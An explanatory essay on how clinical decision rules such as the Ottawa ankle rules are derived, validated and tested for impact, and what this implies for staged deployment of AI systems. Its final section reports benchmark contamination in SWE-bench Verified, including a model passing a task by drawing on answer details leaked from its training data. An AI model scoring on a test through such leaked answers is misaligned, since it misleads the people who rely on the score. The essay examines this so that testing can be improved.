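# What the validation of clinical decision rules teaches about staged deployment of AI in high-stakes settings

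## Clinical decision rules and the stages by which they are tested

A clinical decision rule is a score, checklist or formula that turns a few findings from a patient's history, physical examination or simple tests into a probability or a recommended action. Other names include "clinical prediction rule" and "risk score". A rule can help a clinician judge, for example, how likely it is that chest pain comes from the heart, or whether an injured ankle needs an X-ray. Since the 1980s, medical researchers have been working out what evidence a rule needs before clinicians rely on it, and anyone who wants to deploy an AI system where mistakes injure people faces much the same problem.

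*Methodological standards for the development and evaluation of clinical prediction rules* (Cowley, Farewell and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes assistive rules, which give a probability and leave the decision to the clinician, from directive rules, which recommend a test or a treatment. One assistive rule in the review estimates the risk of nausea and vomiting after surgery. It starts from a constant and adds 1.27 if the patient is female, 0.65 for a history of motion sickness or postoperative nausea, 0.72 for not smoking and 0.78 for opioid painkillers after the operation. If the total is *s*, the predicted risk is 1/(1 + e^−*s*). Each addition multiplies the odds of the outcome, so being female raises them by a factor of e^1.27, or about 3.6. The weights come from logistic regression, which fits them all together to the records of patients whose outcomes are known. To turn such a formula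 into a directive rule, someone also has to choose a decision threshold, the risk at which acting becomes better than not acting.

### How to measure a rule's performance

Suppose a rule sorts 1,000 invented patients into three groups by predicted risk, and 100 of the patients turn out to have the condition.

| Predicted risk | Patients | With the condition | Without it | Observed frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
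| 2% | 500 | 10 | 490 | 2% |
| 10% | 300 | 30 | 270 | 10% |
| 40% | 200 | 60 | 140 | 30% |
| All | 1,000 | 100 | 900 | 10% |

Calibration is how well predicted risks match observed frequencies. Here they match in the two lower groups but not in the top one, where the rule predicts 40% and 30% have the condition.

Discrimination is how well the rule ranks people with the condition above people without it. The usual measure is the AUC (area under the curve, also called the C statistic), which is the probability that a randomly chosen person with the condition has a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen person without it, with ties counting half. Random ranking gives an AUC of 0.5, perfect ranking gives 1, and the predictions in this table give 0.79. A good AUC does not guarantee good calibration. If the top group's predicted risk were changed to 90%, the AUC would stay at 0.79 because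 the ranking would be the same, but the prediction for those 200 patients would be three times too high.

If the clinician flags everyone with a predicted risk of 10% or more, 500 people get a flag. Sensitivity, the share of people with the condition who get a flag, is 90 out of 100, or 90%. Specificity, the share of people without the condition who get no flag, is 490 out of 900, or 54%. Positive predictive value, the share of flagged people who have the condition, is 90 out of 500, or 18%. If the clinician flags only the top group, sensitivity drops to 60%, while specificity rises to 84% and positive predictive value to 30%.

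Positive predictive value also depends on how common the condition is. If sensitivity stays at 90% and specificity at 54%, but 2% of the population has the condition instead of 10%, only about 4% of flags are correct. None of these figures accounts for the harm of a missed case relative to the harm of a false alarm. Researchers use another measure, net benefit, to weigh the two.

### Why accuracy on the original data is not enough

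A rule nearly always looks good on the patients who supplied the data for it. Researchers who search dozens of findings for predictors of an outcome will pick up some that correlate with it by chance, and those correlations will not hold in new patients. Even a real pattern may not hold at another hospital, which may see different patients or record the outcome differently. Charlson (1987) reported complication rates from 2% to 23% within a single risk class, and argued that differences in how doctors look for and define complications may explain such discrepancies. If so, a rule can seem to fail at a new hospital only because complications are measured differently there.

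Even an accurate rule may not improve decisions, because doctors may ignore it or it may only confirm what they already thought. Wasson, Sox and Neff, who set out the field's first methodological standards in 1985, reviewed 33 published reports of rules. Only 34% of the reports measured how often the rule misclassified patients, and only two (6%) described any effect on care. The later guide *Prognosis and prognostic research* advises that clinicians should not use unvalidated models, and that models should preferably be validated on patients from other centres.

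### The Ottawa ankle rules

Few rules have met these demands as fully as the Ottawa ankle rules. Around 1990, nearly everyone who came to an emergency department with a hurt ankle had an X-ray, and fewer than 15% had a fracture. Stiell (1991) confirmed this low yield in two large university hospitals in a master's thesis at the University of Ottawa, *A study to develop clinical decision rules for the emergency department use*. According to Cowley and colleagues, most clinicians believed a fracture highly unlikely in these patients but ordered the X-ray anyway. They lacked a criterion safe enough to justify leaving it out. The rules therefore aim for a sensitivity near 100% and accept lower specificity in exchange. Bachmann, Kolb and colleagues (2003) point out in *Accuracy of Ottawa ankle rules to exclude fractures of the ankle and* that even a modest specificity avoids many X-rays when almost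 every patient gets one.

The derivation appeared as *A study to develop clinical decision rules for the use of radiography* (1992). Emergency physicians examined 750 adults and wrote down 32 standardized findings for each before the X-ray, so that the film could not influence the examination. The investigators checked how reliably physicians recorded each finding and then looked for the combination that best picked out fractures. All 70 significant fractures of the malleoli, the bony knobs on either side of the ankle, fell among patients who had pain there and who also met at least one of these criteria:

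- age 55 or over
- tenderness of the bone at the back edge or tip of either malleolus
- inability to bear weight both right after the injury and in the emergency department

The rule had a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 40.1%. Using it would have avoided about 248 of the 619 X-ray series that showed no significant fracture, or 36% of all 689 series.

This result deserved little trust on its own because it rested on 70 fractures and 32 candidate findings, or about two fractures per candidate. Cowley and colleagues advise at least ten cases of the outcome per predictor. The validation study, *Decision rules for the use of radiography in acute ankle injuries* (1993), tested and refined the original rules on 1,032 new adult patients, then tested the refined rules on another 453. The second group was needed because the rules had been adjusted to the first, which could no longer serve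 as an independent check. The current version has no age criterion. It calls for an ankle X-ray if there is bone tenderness at one of the specified spots or if the patient cannot walk four steps, and a companion rule covers the midfoot.

Other teams have since tested the rules in many countries. Bachmann and colleagues pooled 27 studies of 15,581 patients, in which 47 patients (0.3%) had a fracture despite a negative result. Specificity ranged from 10% to 79%. They suggest this may be because examiners press differently and patients express pain differently. *Diagnostic accuracy of the Ottawa Ankle and Midfoot Rules* (Beckenkamp, Lin and colleagues, 2017) reviewed 66 studies and put the ankle rule's sensitivity at 99.4% and its specificity at 35.3%, though the studies with a low risk of bias gave lower accuracy.

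*Diagnostic accuracy of the Ottawa ankle rule to exclude fractures in acute* (Gomes, Chau and colleagues, 2022) pooled 15 studies of adults and found a sensitivity of 91%, with single results as low as 59%. The average is misleading because two of the sixteen data sets (one study supplied two) contain 113 of the 130 missed fractures, while the other fourteen together give a sensitivity of 98%. Gomes and colleagues trace the low figure to three papers, one of them on a purely military population, and can offer only possible reasons for it. So the rules work nearly everywhere, but in a few places they, or the people who applied them, did badly, and a doctor in one of those places could not have learned this from the worldwide average.

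Separate studies tested whether the rules change care. *Implementation of the Ottawa ankle rules* (1994) followed 2,342 adults at two hospitals over the five months before and five months after physicians at one of them adopted the rules. Ankle X-rays fell by 28% at the hospital that adopted the rules and rose by 2% at the other. Patients without a fracture left after an average of 80 minutes if they had no X-ray and 116 minutes if they had one. The rules identified all 74 malleolar fractures, but the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity extended down to 0.95, so the study could not rule out that the rules miss one fracture in twenty.

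Stiell, Wells and colleagues (1995) ran the larger test, reported in *Multicentre trial to introduce the Ottawa ankle rules for use of radiography*. They taught the rules to more than 200 physicians at eight Canadian hospitals, using a one-hour lecture, pocket cards and posters, and compared the year before with a year after. Among 12,777 adults, the share sent for an ankle X-ray fell from 82.8% to 60.9%, and it fell at every hospital. Telephone follow-up found a late-diagnosed fracture in 0.5% of the patients who had not had an X-ray and in 0.4% of those who had. The physician had applied the rules correctly in only one of the seven missed fractures in the group without X-rays, and all the patients healed.

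The design has two weaknesses. There were no control hospitals over the same period, so some other change between the two years could have contributed to the drop. Stiell and colleagues also had no data on missed fractures for the earlier year, so their finding that missed fractures did not increase rests on comparing patients with and without X-rays in the later year.

A randomized trial answers the first objection. Auleley, Ravaud and colleagues randomized five Paris teaching hospitals where nearly every patient with an ankle injury had been getting an X-ray (*Implementation of the Ottawa ankle rules in France*, 1997). The share X-rayed fell to 78.9% in the hospitals that introduced the rules, compared with 99% in the others. Five hospitals are not many to randomize, but the reduction was roughly the same size as in Canada. When the investigators stopped the meetings and pocket cards and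 left only posters, the share rose to 83.1%.

### Three stages and five levels of evidence

It is widely agreed that a clinical decision rule should pass through three main stages, and the studies of the Ottawa rules fall into these stages. In derivation, researchers build the rule from data on one group of patients. This stage includes internal validation, in which they estimate the rule's performance from the same data, for example by repeatedly resampling them. In external validation, researchers test the unchanged rule on patients from another time, place or kind of setting. An impact study compares care with and without the rule and measures decisions, outcomes or costs.

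Cowley and colleagues tie these stages to a five-level scale, which they adapted from Reilly and Evans. Reilly and Evans argued in *Translating clinical research into clinical practice* (2006) that without an impact study, clinicians cannot know whether using a rule will help or harm. The last column, added here, shows where the Ottawa studies belong.

| Level | Evidence | What a clinician may do | Ottawa ankle rules |
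|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Derivation only | Not yet use the rule in patient care | 750 adults, 1992 |
| 2 | Narrow validation: a prospective test in one setting | Use it cautiously in patients like those in the derivation | Two university hospitals, 1993 |
| 3 | Broad validation: varied settings, patients and clinicians | Trust the accuracy of its predictions | Dozens of studies in many countries |
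| 4 | Narrow impact: better decisions in one setting | Let it inform decisions, cautiously, in similar settings | One hospital with a control, 1994 |
| 5 | Broad impact: better decisions in varied settings | Use it in varied settings, confident of a benefit | Eight Canadian hospitals, 1995; five in Paris, 1997 |

Cowley and colleagues allow one arguable exception at the lowest stage, for a rule that its developers intend for only one setting. The stages also do not always happen in order. For example, the first impact study of the Ottawa rules came out in 1994, before most of the validations by other teams.

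The most important step is from level 3 to level 4. At level 3, clinicians can trust a rule's predictions, but only at level 4 is there evidence that acting on them helps patients or saves money. An accurate rule may not do either. The Canadian CT Head Rule, which helps doctors decide who needs a brain scan after a head injury, has a sensitivity of 99–100%. Yet *Effectiveness of implementation strategies for increasing clinicians’ use of five validated imaging* (Kharel, Zadro and colleagues, 2024) describes a randomized trial in which scanning increased after a campaign to introduce the rule through meetings, guidelines and reminders. Very few rules have been tested in an impact study.

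### Advisory and agentic AI systems

An advisory AI system gives information or recommendations to a person who makes the decision. An agentic system takes actions itself, such as issuing an order or changing a record. The same model can be used in either. Software that tells a doctor "no X-ray needed" is advisory, but it becomes agentic if it cancels the X-ray itself. Assistive and directive clinical decision rules are therefore both advisory, since a person still has to carry out a directive rule.

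The 1995 trial shows why the difference matters for testing. Stiell and colleagues left every decision to the treating physician. Of the 1,090 important fractures in the year the rules were in use, six were in patients whom the physician had judged not to need an X-ray under the rules. The physicians ordered X-rays for these patients anyway, mostly because the ankle was badly swollen. If software had applied the rules and cancelled the X-rays, those six people would probably have gone home with an undiagnosed fracture. Six in 1,090 is a small number, and perhaps tolerable for ankles. But the trial measured the safety of the rules and the doctors together, so an agentic version would have to be tested separately.

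Which of these stages should advisory and agentic AI systems pass before consequential use, and in what form? Developers already speak of staged deployment, meaning that a system gets more users, cases or authority only after it meets conditions set in advance. Medicine has decades of experience with which problems such conditions catch and which they miss. But the Ottawa rules are an easy case. They fit on a pocket card, they have hardly changed since 1993, and an X-ray shows within the hour whether they were right. An AI system may take in a whole medical record, its developer may replace it within months, and the outcome that would prove it wrong may take years to appear or go unnoticed. Some of the stages may be too slow for such a system, and others may be too lenient.

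## How many rules reach each stage, and how many are used without reaching it

The Ottawa ankle rules took three years to go from derivation to an impact study at eight hospitals. To learn how unusual that is, researchers have to pick newly published rules at random and see what became of each one. Arshi, Cowley and colleagues (2025) did this across all fields of medicine in *External validation, impact assessment and clinical utilization of clinical prediction models*.

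### What became of 109 models

They randomly sampled 10,660 records from a search of two medical databases for 1995 to 2020 and found 109 articles that developed a prediction model by regression, the family of methods behind the formula for postoperative nausea. Most of the studies were small, with a median of 305 patients. Only 28% of the articles gave any information about calibration.

The reviewers then screened 5,821 publications that cited these articles, up to February 2022. They counted any test on a different population or a different period as an external validation. They also defined impact studies broadly, including economic analyses and simple before-and-after comparisons.

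Even so, Arshi and colleagues found later external validations for only 18 of the 109 articles (17%). For 10 of those 18, someone outside the original team had published one. There had been little time to validate the articles from 2020, so they also estimated the probability of validation within fixed periods, counting each article only for the years they could observe it. That probability was 13% within five years and 16% (95% confidence interval 8% to 23%) within ten. A model with no external validation after five years is therefore unlikely to get one in the next five.

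Only one article's model had any impact studies. It had two, published six and eight years after the model, and both reported a favourable effect but had a weak design. The probability of an impact study within ten years was 1% (0% to 4%).

Arshi and colleagues also asked the models' developers whether the models had been used in ordinary care, outside research. They received replies for 34 articles, and 17 of the replies were yes. The median number of sites was five, but a quarter of these models were in use at 347 sites or more. Only four of the 17 had an external validation after publication, and none had an impact study. Two of the 17 had an external validation in the original article. These two may be among the four, so between 11 and 13 of the models in clinical use had no published external validation.

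The survey response is the weakest part of this evidence. Only 31% replied, and authors whose models are in use have more reason to answer, so the survey doesn't show that clinicians use half of all published models. Authors may also overstate the use of their own work. But even if none of the other 75 models ever reached a clinic, 17 of 109 would have been in use, about as many as ever had a later external validation and far more than the one with an impact study.

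The citation search probably missed some validations too. In earlier research, such searches found only 20% to 54% of the relevant studies, although Arshi and colleagues searched two citation databases to improve on this. The figure for impact studies would still be low, at about 5%, if the search had found only one in five. The sample also contains only regression models, so it is not direct evidence of how often anyone tests machine-learning models.

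### Why other counts are higher

Other researchers have counted tested rules and got much higher figures. *Developing an international register of clinical prediction rules* (Keogh, Wallace and colleagues, 2014) collected 434 rules relevant to primary care, of which 54.8% had a validation study and 2.8% (about 12 rules) had an impact study. *External Validations of Cardiovascular Clinical Prediction Models* (Wessler, Nelson and colleagues, 2021) found no external validation for 807 of the 1,382 models (58%) in a registry at Tufts Medical Center in Boston, leaving 42% with at least one. *Predictors for independent external validation of cardiovascular risk clinical prediction rules* (Ban, Stevens and Perera, 2018) counted only validations by researchers with no traceable tie to the developers, and found them for 29 of 125 rules.

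| Collection | Number | With a validation | With an impact study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample from all fields, 1995–2020 | 109 | 17% after publication; 23% if tests in the original article count | 1% |
| Register of primary care rules, 1965–2009 | 434 | 54.8% | 2.8% |
| Registry of cardiovascular models, 1990–2015 | 1,382 | 42% | Not counted |
| Rules for cardiovascular risk in the general population | 125 | 23%, by independent researchers | Not counted |

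Much of the gap comes from where the researchers looked. Keogh and colleagues searched 30 hand-picked journals, including the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the *Lancet* and *JAMA*, then added rules from textbooks and experts' own collections. The database search supplied only 37% of the rules. Rules that experts remember or textbooks include are more likely than most to have been tested. The Tufts registry is also selective, because it includes a model only if the article presents it in a form that allows predictions for new patients. Many published models don't meet that condition, and outsiders can hardly test them.

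The field matters as well. Within the Tufts registry, 81% of models for arrhythmias had an external validation, but only five conditions reached 50%.

The counts also depend on how each study defines validation. Keogh and colleagues' register includes validations published in the same article as the derivation. Arshi and colleagues' main figure leaves those out, and including them raises it from 17% to 23%. Ban and colleagues were stricter still. They found 33 rules validated by a team that shared no author with the original one, but rejected four because some of the validators had previously written papers with the developers.

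Some researchers split one group of patients at random, build the model on one part, and call the test on the other part external validation. This is only internal validation, because all the patients come from the same place and time. *Risk of bias and applicability of prediction models* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed seven models for patients with an infection caused by dialysis. One had been externally validated, but counting split samples would raise the number to three.

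The chance that someone has validated a rule depends on where it was found. It is roughly even for a rule from a well-known textbook and closer to one in five for a model from a literature search. The figures for impact studies hardly depend on the source, because such studies are rare in both collections that counted them. *Systematic review of the effects of care* (Sanders, Rathbone and colleagues, 2017) searched all fields of medicine for randomized trials of diagnostic rules and found 27.

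In *Number of Publications on New Clinical Prediction Models*, Arshi, Wynants and colleagues used the same random sample to estimate how many articles developed new models between 1995 and 2020. They estimated about 83,000 articles with regression models and 148,000 with models of any kind. Extrapolating to 2024 raises the total to nearly 250,000. If the ten-year rate of 16% holds for all the regression articles, about 70,000 of them will have no later external validation ten years after publication.

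The same method gives an estimate of about 36,000 articles reporting an external validation in those years, or one for every four that developed a model. That ratio is higher than 16%, but many of the validations test the same few models. The Tufts registry lists 94 validations of one score for the risk of heart surgery.

### Three meanings of "fail"

It would be wrong to sum up these counts by saying that most clinical decision rules fail. A rule can fall short in at least three ways:

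- Nobody has tested it on new patients.
- Someone has tested it on new patients and found it inaccurate.
- It is accurate, but care is no better with it than without it, as the trial of the Canadian CT Head Rule suggested.

The counts measure only whether a test has been published. A model with no published external validation may be excellent, and its developers or a hospital may have tested it without publishing the result.

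A rule counted here as validated did not necessarily pass. Wessler and colleagues included any report that claimed to study a model on new patients, whatever the result, and most models ranked the new patients less well than those in the original data. Many of the tests were also incomplete. Only 200 of the 1,382 models had any calibration result from new patients, about a third of the number with a validation. The share of rules that have passed a good external test must therefore be lower than any percentage in the table. There are too few impact studies for these counts to show how common it is for an accurate rule not to improve care.

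Each problem needs a different response. An untested rule needs a test, and an inaccurate one needs refitting or retirement. If a rule is accurate but useless, the way clinicians receive its output may need to change. An untested model that nobody uses wastes research money but hurts no one. The 11 to 13 untested models in clinical use are the worrying ones, because if some of them are inaccurate, the people who rely on them have no published result from which they could find out.

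### Why the testing stops

Building a model has become easier because data and statistical software are readily available. Testing someone else's model earns researchers less credit than building a new one. Arshi and colleagues suspect that funders' preference for new work discourages researchers from evaluating existing models.

Many developers seem not to look for an existing rule before deriving their own. Ban, Wallace and colleagues (2017), in *Why do authors derive new cardiovascular clinical prediction rules*, read the introductions of 85 articles that derived a cardiovascular rule and found that 33 cited no earlier rule. Of the 54 authors who answered a survey, 91% agreed that citing earlier rules was important, but only 46% said they had known of one when they derived their own. Among the articles that did discuss earlier rules, eight justified a new one partly by the thin evidence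 for the old ones, often a lack of validation, although the new rules also needed validation.

The later stages also take more work. A researcher can test a model on an existing data set without leaving the office. Deng, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Translating machine learning innovations into clinical practice*, point out that a test on live cases requires a hospital's cooperation, formal approvals and someone to maintain the system throughout. They add that such a test may expose problems the original study did not, which may deter researchers.

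Researchers who want to validate a published model often find that part of it is missing. Only 37 of the 109 articles in the follow-up study gave the complete formula, though others offered a chart or a points score. In Arshi and colleagues' analysis, models that the article presented in some usable form received their first external validation at about four times the rate of the others (hazard ratio 4.25, confidence interval 1.60 to 11.2). The interval is wide because the estimate is based on only 18 validated models. The researchers also had not planned this analysis in advance.

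Ban and colleagues found the same pattern in their cardiovascular rules. Independent researchers had validated 24 of the 78 rules published with enough information to calculate a patient's risk (31%), but only 5 of the 47 published without it (11%). Some of this difference may arise because teams that publish the full formula are generally more careful or keener for others to use their model. Still, it is hard to see how anyone could check a rule's predictions without being able to calculate them.

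Finally, clinicians and hospitals use rules without waiting for the evidence. Plüddemann, Wallace and colleagues (2014), in *Clinical prediction rules in practice*, surveyed 401 British general practitioners, whose most common reasons for using a rule were to guide treatment and to comply with local policy. *Clinical prediction rules to aid patient management in primary care* (2014), a news item from RCSI, the Irish medical university involved in the survey, reported little agreement among clinical guidelines about which rule to prefer. Complying with local policy may therefore not have meant using a well-tested rule.

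In *Influence of research evidence on the use of cardiovascular clinical prediction rules*, Ban, Perera and Williams (2023) asked 29 American primary care clinicians whether they considered evidence when choosing a rule, and 25 said they did. But interviews with 15 of the 29 showed that some looked up the studies but often judged them by their size or funding instead of their design. Others assumed that the evidence was sound without judging it themselves.

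This leaves the developer of a popular rule with little reason to test it. If people will adopt the rule without a test, a good result gains the developer little, and a bad one could end the rule's use.

### Which of these incentives apply to AI developers

Medical machine learning has the same gaps, and they may be wider. Deng and colleagues cite a count of 10,462 machine-learning algorithms, fewer than 1% of which had a reported external validation. That count draws on 220 systematic reviews rather than the original studies, so it may well have missed some. Narrower reviews report higher shares. *Artificial intelligence models for predicting acute kidney injury* (2025) reports external validation in a third of its studies, mostly on public databases. *Performance of diabetes risk prediction models* (2025) reports it for 21.6% of models, and all the validated ones are regression models.

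AI companies also feel the pull towards novelty, but they compete through new releases instead of journal articles. A company that expects to replace a model within months has little reason to spend a year validating it, and the replacement then comes out without its own validation.

An outside tester can test an AI model without its internal parameters if the developer lets the tester send it cases and record the answers. In that respect, a commercial AI system can be easier to test than a model published without its formula. But to serve the same purpose as a published formula, this access must be to the version that clinicians will use, with the same instructions and connections to patient records, and that version must stay unchanged until the test is over.

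Adoption ahead of evidence is probably a greater danger with AI than with a paper score. Stiell and colleagues had to teach the ankle rules to physicians hospital by hospital, whereas a software update can give a new system to every doctor in a hospital network overnight. But a company that runs its model on its own servers can know which customers have access, and can refuse to extend that access until the system has passed a test. Researchers who publish a score cannot stop anyone from using it and usually do not know who does. A company that releases its model for anyone to download is in much the same position.

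Staged deployment depends on the power to hold a system back, but the company with that power loses sales whenever it uses it. A hospital or regulator that wants the tests done would therefore be wise to require them for purchase or approval, and to have someone other than the developer run them.

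## Stating the intended use and building the system to be tested

An outside tester has to know what a rule is for and exactly which rule to test. Medical researchers settle both during derivation, and careful ones write most of it down before they look at the data. Cowley and colleagues add that researchers should first check whether anyone needs a new rule. The need is clearest where clinicians find a decision hard, often get it wrong, and cause serious harm by their mistakes.

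The table lists what a sound derivation specifies, with the Ottawa ankle rules as the example. The last column applies the same items to a hypothetical AI system that reads family doctors' letters to a skin clinic.

| Item | Ottawa ankle rules | AI system for a skin clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | Whether to X-ray the ankle | Whether a patient goes on the urgent or the routine list |
| Population | Adults who come to an emergency department with an ankle injury | Adults whom family doctors refer to this clinic |
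| Moment of use | At the physical examination, before any X-ray | When the letter arrives, before a dermatologist reads it |
| Inputs | What the physician can find at that examination | The letter and any photograph that came with it |
| Outcome and its judge | A significant fracture on the X-ray film | Skin cancer within a year, confirmed by a pathologist who has not seen the system's output |
| Specification | The printed criteria | Model version, instructions, tools and permissions |

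Researchers seldom state when clinicians should measure the predictors and apply the rule, according to a study that Cowley and colleagues cite. Yet a rule can use only the information that exists when clinicians apply it.

The specification has to be complete and correct, including the sign of every number. Cowley and colleagues print the constant in the formula for nausea after surgery as 2.28, which almost certainly should be −2.28. Omitting the minus sign raises the predicted risk for a male smoker with no other risk factor from 9% to 91%. Someone who tested the printed version would get the right AUC but terrible calibration, and might well blame the rule. *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) sets out what a study should report so that others can appraise and use its model.

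### How derivations go wrong

Researchers who try many predictors on few patients risk overfitting, which means picking up chance patterns. They can estimate how much accuracy the model will lose in new patients by bootstrapping. They draw perhaps 500 samples from their own data, each the size of the original, with some patients appearing more than once and others not at all. On each sample they repeat every step of the derivation, including the choice of predictors, and measure how much worse the resulting model does on the original data than on the sample. The average drop is their estimate of how much the published accuracy is too high. If they skip a step, this estimate will be too small.

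The usual advice of ten cases per predictor refers to all the candidates, including those the researchers tried and dropped. Bouwmeester, Zuithoff and colleagues (2012), in *Reporting and Methods in Clinical Prediction Research*, examined 71 prediction studies from six leading medical journals. Going by the predictors in the final model, 84 of 124 models had more than ten cases for each. But for 82 of the 124 the researchers had not reported how many candidates they started with, and half of the other 42 had fewer than ten cases per candidate. (Ten is only a rule of thumb, and simulation studies disagree about whether it is enough.)

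A subtler fault comes from inputs that already reveal what the clinician suspects. A doctor who suspects pneumonia orders a chest X-ray, so a model that uses the order as an input will predict pneumonia well, but only because the doctor already suspected it. The first sepsis model from Epic, a maker of hospital record software, had antibiotic orders among its inputs. Bootstrapping cannot reveal this fault because the orders are in every sample, and a test at another hospital may miss it too if doctors there order in the same way. Researchers can detect it by checking whether accuracy falls when they remove the input or count only the predictions made before the doctor acted.

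The outcome can be contaminated as well. If the specialist who diagnoses the patients has seen the findings used in the rule, the rule and the diagnosis will agree partly because they rest on the same information. Researchers can measure this effect by having someone who has not seen those findings judge the cases again. Only 12 of the 68 relevant studies in Bouwmeester and colleagues' review reported such blinding, although in 11 others the outcome was death from any cause, which requires little judgment. Cowley and colleagues accept that blinding is not always possible, since some diagnoses require a panel to consider everything known about the patient.

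The simplest way to handle missing data is to drop every patient with a gap in their record, and at least 45 of 69 studies did so. But gaps are rarely random. In an example from Cowley and colleagues, people with high blood pressure may miss appointments because of headaches, which leaves a healthier group than the one the rule is for. A reader can spot the problem by comparing the number of patients enrolled with the number analysed. Statisticians generally prefer multiple imputation, in which they fill each gap several times with plausible values, fit the model to each completed data set and average the results. Five of the 69 studies used it. The method usually relies on the assumption that the recorded data account for the gaps, which nobody can verify from those data.

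Finally, researchers may choose a cut-off after seeing the results. Suppose 20 patients in a study have the disease, and the researchers set the cut-off at the lowest score among them. Sensitivity is then 100% because the cut-off was chosen to include every case. But a new patient with the disease is equally likely to take any place in a ranking with those 20, and so has a 1 in 21 chance of scoring below them all. The researchers should therefore expect to miss about 5% of cases, even among patients of the same kind. They can avoid this overestimate by choosing the cut-off beforehand, based on the harms of a missed case and a false alarm, or by testing it on patients whose data weren't used to choose it.

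### PROBAST and later performance

Since 2019, reviewers have had a standard checklist for these faults, PROBAST (Prediction model Risk Of Bias ASsessment Tool). It has 20 questions about the participants, predictors, outcome and analysis. Under its original scoring, reviewers rate the whole model at high risk of bias if any one of the four areas is at high risk.

Venema, Wessler and colleagues (2021), in *Large-scale validation of the prediction model risk of bias assessment Tool (PROBAST)*, investigated whether a model's PROBAST rating predicts how it performs on new patients. They cut the checklist to six questions and tried it on 102 models, where it identified 96 of the 98 that the full version rated at high risk of bias. They then applied the short version to all 556 models in the Tufts registry that they counted as externally validated. They rated 527 (95%) high-risk and 20 low-risk.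 For the other nine, the articles gave too little information for a rating.

Loss of discrimination was measured as a share of the AUC above 0.5, the value for random ranking. The median loss on new patients was 11.7% for high-risk models and 0.9% for low-risk ones. With these losses, an AUC of 0.80 on the derivation data would drop to about 0.765 for a high-risk model and 0.797 for a low-risk one.

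The 95% figure sounds worse than it is, because failing a single question was enough to rate a model high-risk. The high-risk group is therefore very mixed. A quarter of its validations showed a loss of more than 33% and another quarter showed a gain of at least 2.6%, so a buyer can learn little about any one model from its rating. The figure for low-risk models comes from only 28 validations. Raters also disagreed about which models were sound. The two who applied the full checklist gave the same overall verdict 90% of the time, but because nearly every model was rated high-risk, most of that agreement would have occurred by chance (a kappa of 0.33, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect).

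Still, the difference held up when Venema and colleagues adjusted for sample size, how closely the new patients resembled the original ones and other features of the studies. Models with fewer faults also generally lost less. Teams that follow the checklist may be better in other ways too, so the methods may not explain the whole difference. *Systematic metareview of prediction studies demonstrates stable trends in bias* covers 139 reviews that used PROBAST. High risk of bias, mostly due to faults in the analysis, stayed about as common over time.

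*PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025) revised the checklist to cover machine learning. It now has 16 questions about building a model and a separate 18 about testing it, because a careful test can give trustworthy figures for a badly built model. One new question is about data leakage, in which development data slip into the test. Another is about common ways of handling rare outcomes, such as duplicating the few patients who had the outcome until they make up, say, half of the data. Unless someone corrects the model afterwards, its predicted risks will be far too high. The revised checklist also leaves more to judgement, since one bad answer need not mean a bad rating for a whole area.

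Many studies report too little to answer the new checklist's questions. *Machine Learning Prediction Models for Preeclampsia*, a review of models that predict a dangerous complication of pregnancy, kept to the old checklist because the new one was expected to measure mainly poor reporting.

### What to freeze in an AI system

A clinic that buys the referral system in the table needs to write down the same decisions, with a statement of use covering the first five rows and a frozen specification covering the last. The specification needs more than the model's name, because the clinic is testing a particular combination of model version, instructions, tools and permissions, and changing any of them makes a different system.

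Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* shows how much a model's score can depend on the set-up around it. Epoch AI, a research institute, runs its own tests of how well AI models repair software. It publishes the instructions and tools it gives the models, the limits on how much text they may read and write, and the computing environment. In February 2026 it upgraded the software around the models, the environment and the limits, then retested key models. The same models scored significantly higher. Epoch AI gave the new set-up its own version number and by default no longer shows the older results beside the new ones.

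The specification should include the system's permissions because, as with the ankle rules, a test of an advisory version does not cover an agentic one. If the clinic later lets the system reject referrals as well as sort them, a patient with cancer may never get an appointment.

Building an AI system can also go wrong in much the same ways as deriving a clinical rule. A clinic that rewrites the instructions until the model sorts 50 sample letters correctly has fitted the instructions to those letters, and needs new letters to find out how well the instructions work. Missing data are more dangerous with a language model than with a formula, because a clinician cannot complete the nausea formula without knowing whether the patient smokes, but a model may produce a confident answer from a letter with its second page missing. The test set should therefore include incomplete letters, and the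 testers should report any case they leave out. Epoch AI, for instance, drops 16 of the benchmark's 500 tasks because they do not run reliably on its machines, and calculates that this could change a score by at most 3.2 percentage points.

The pass mark is also a cut-off. A company that sets it after seeing the score can always pass, which makes staged deployment pointless.

### Benchmarks that the model has already seen

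Large AI models are also prone to a kind of overfitting that does not affect paper scores. Developers train them on much of the public internet, and the benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks) they use to compare models often come from there too. Researchers call this overlap "contamination". A contaminated model may do well on a benchmark by reproducing answers from its training data.

SWE-bench Verified is the best-documented case. Its 500 tasks come from real repairs to 12 open-source programs. A model gets the program as it was before the repair and a description of the problem, and automated tests check its solution. OpenAI created this version in 2024 and stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an experiment in which one model questioned three others, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google,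 about every task. Each of the three could reproduce the original repair or exact details of the description for some tasks. Google's model did so for one task when given only the task's ID number.

The questioner had access to the correct solution and could have given hints, though OpenAI had another model check the worst cases for hints. The experiment also does not show how many points contamination adds to a score. But OpenAI's own model had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that the description did not call for, and the model's written reasoning showed that it had information about the parameter from the program's later release notes.

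A model can also find the answer during the test, much as a sepsis model can find the doctor's suspicion in the record. An open-source program's files normally include its later history, which contains the human repair. Epoch AI deletes that history and cuts off network access before the model starts.

The tests used to grade the solutions were faulty too. OpenAI had experienced engineers review 138 tasks that an earlier model often failed, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. That is about 82 tasks, or at least 16% of the whole benchmark. Some tests could be passed only by using a particular function name that wasn't in the task description.

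Automated tests can also be too lenient. For *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), the evaluation group METR asked four people who maintain three of the programs to review AI-written repairs that had passed the tests. The maintainers would have rejected many of the repairs. Passing the tests was therefore a poor measure of whether a repair was good enough to use, which is what matters to a maintainer.

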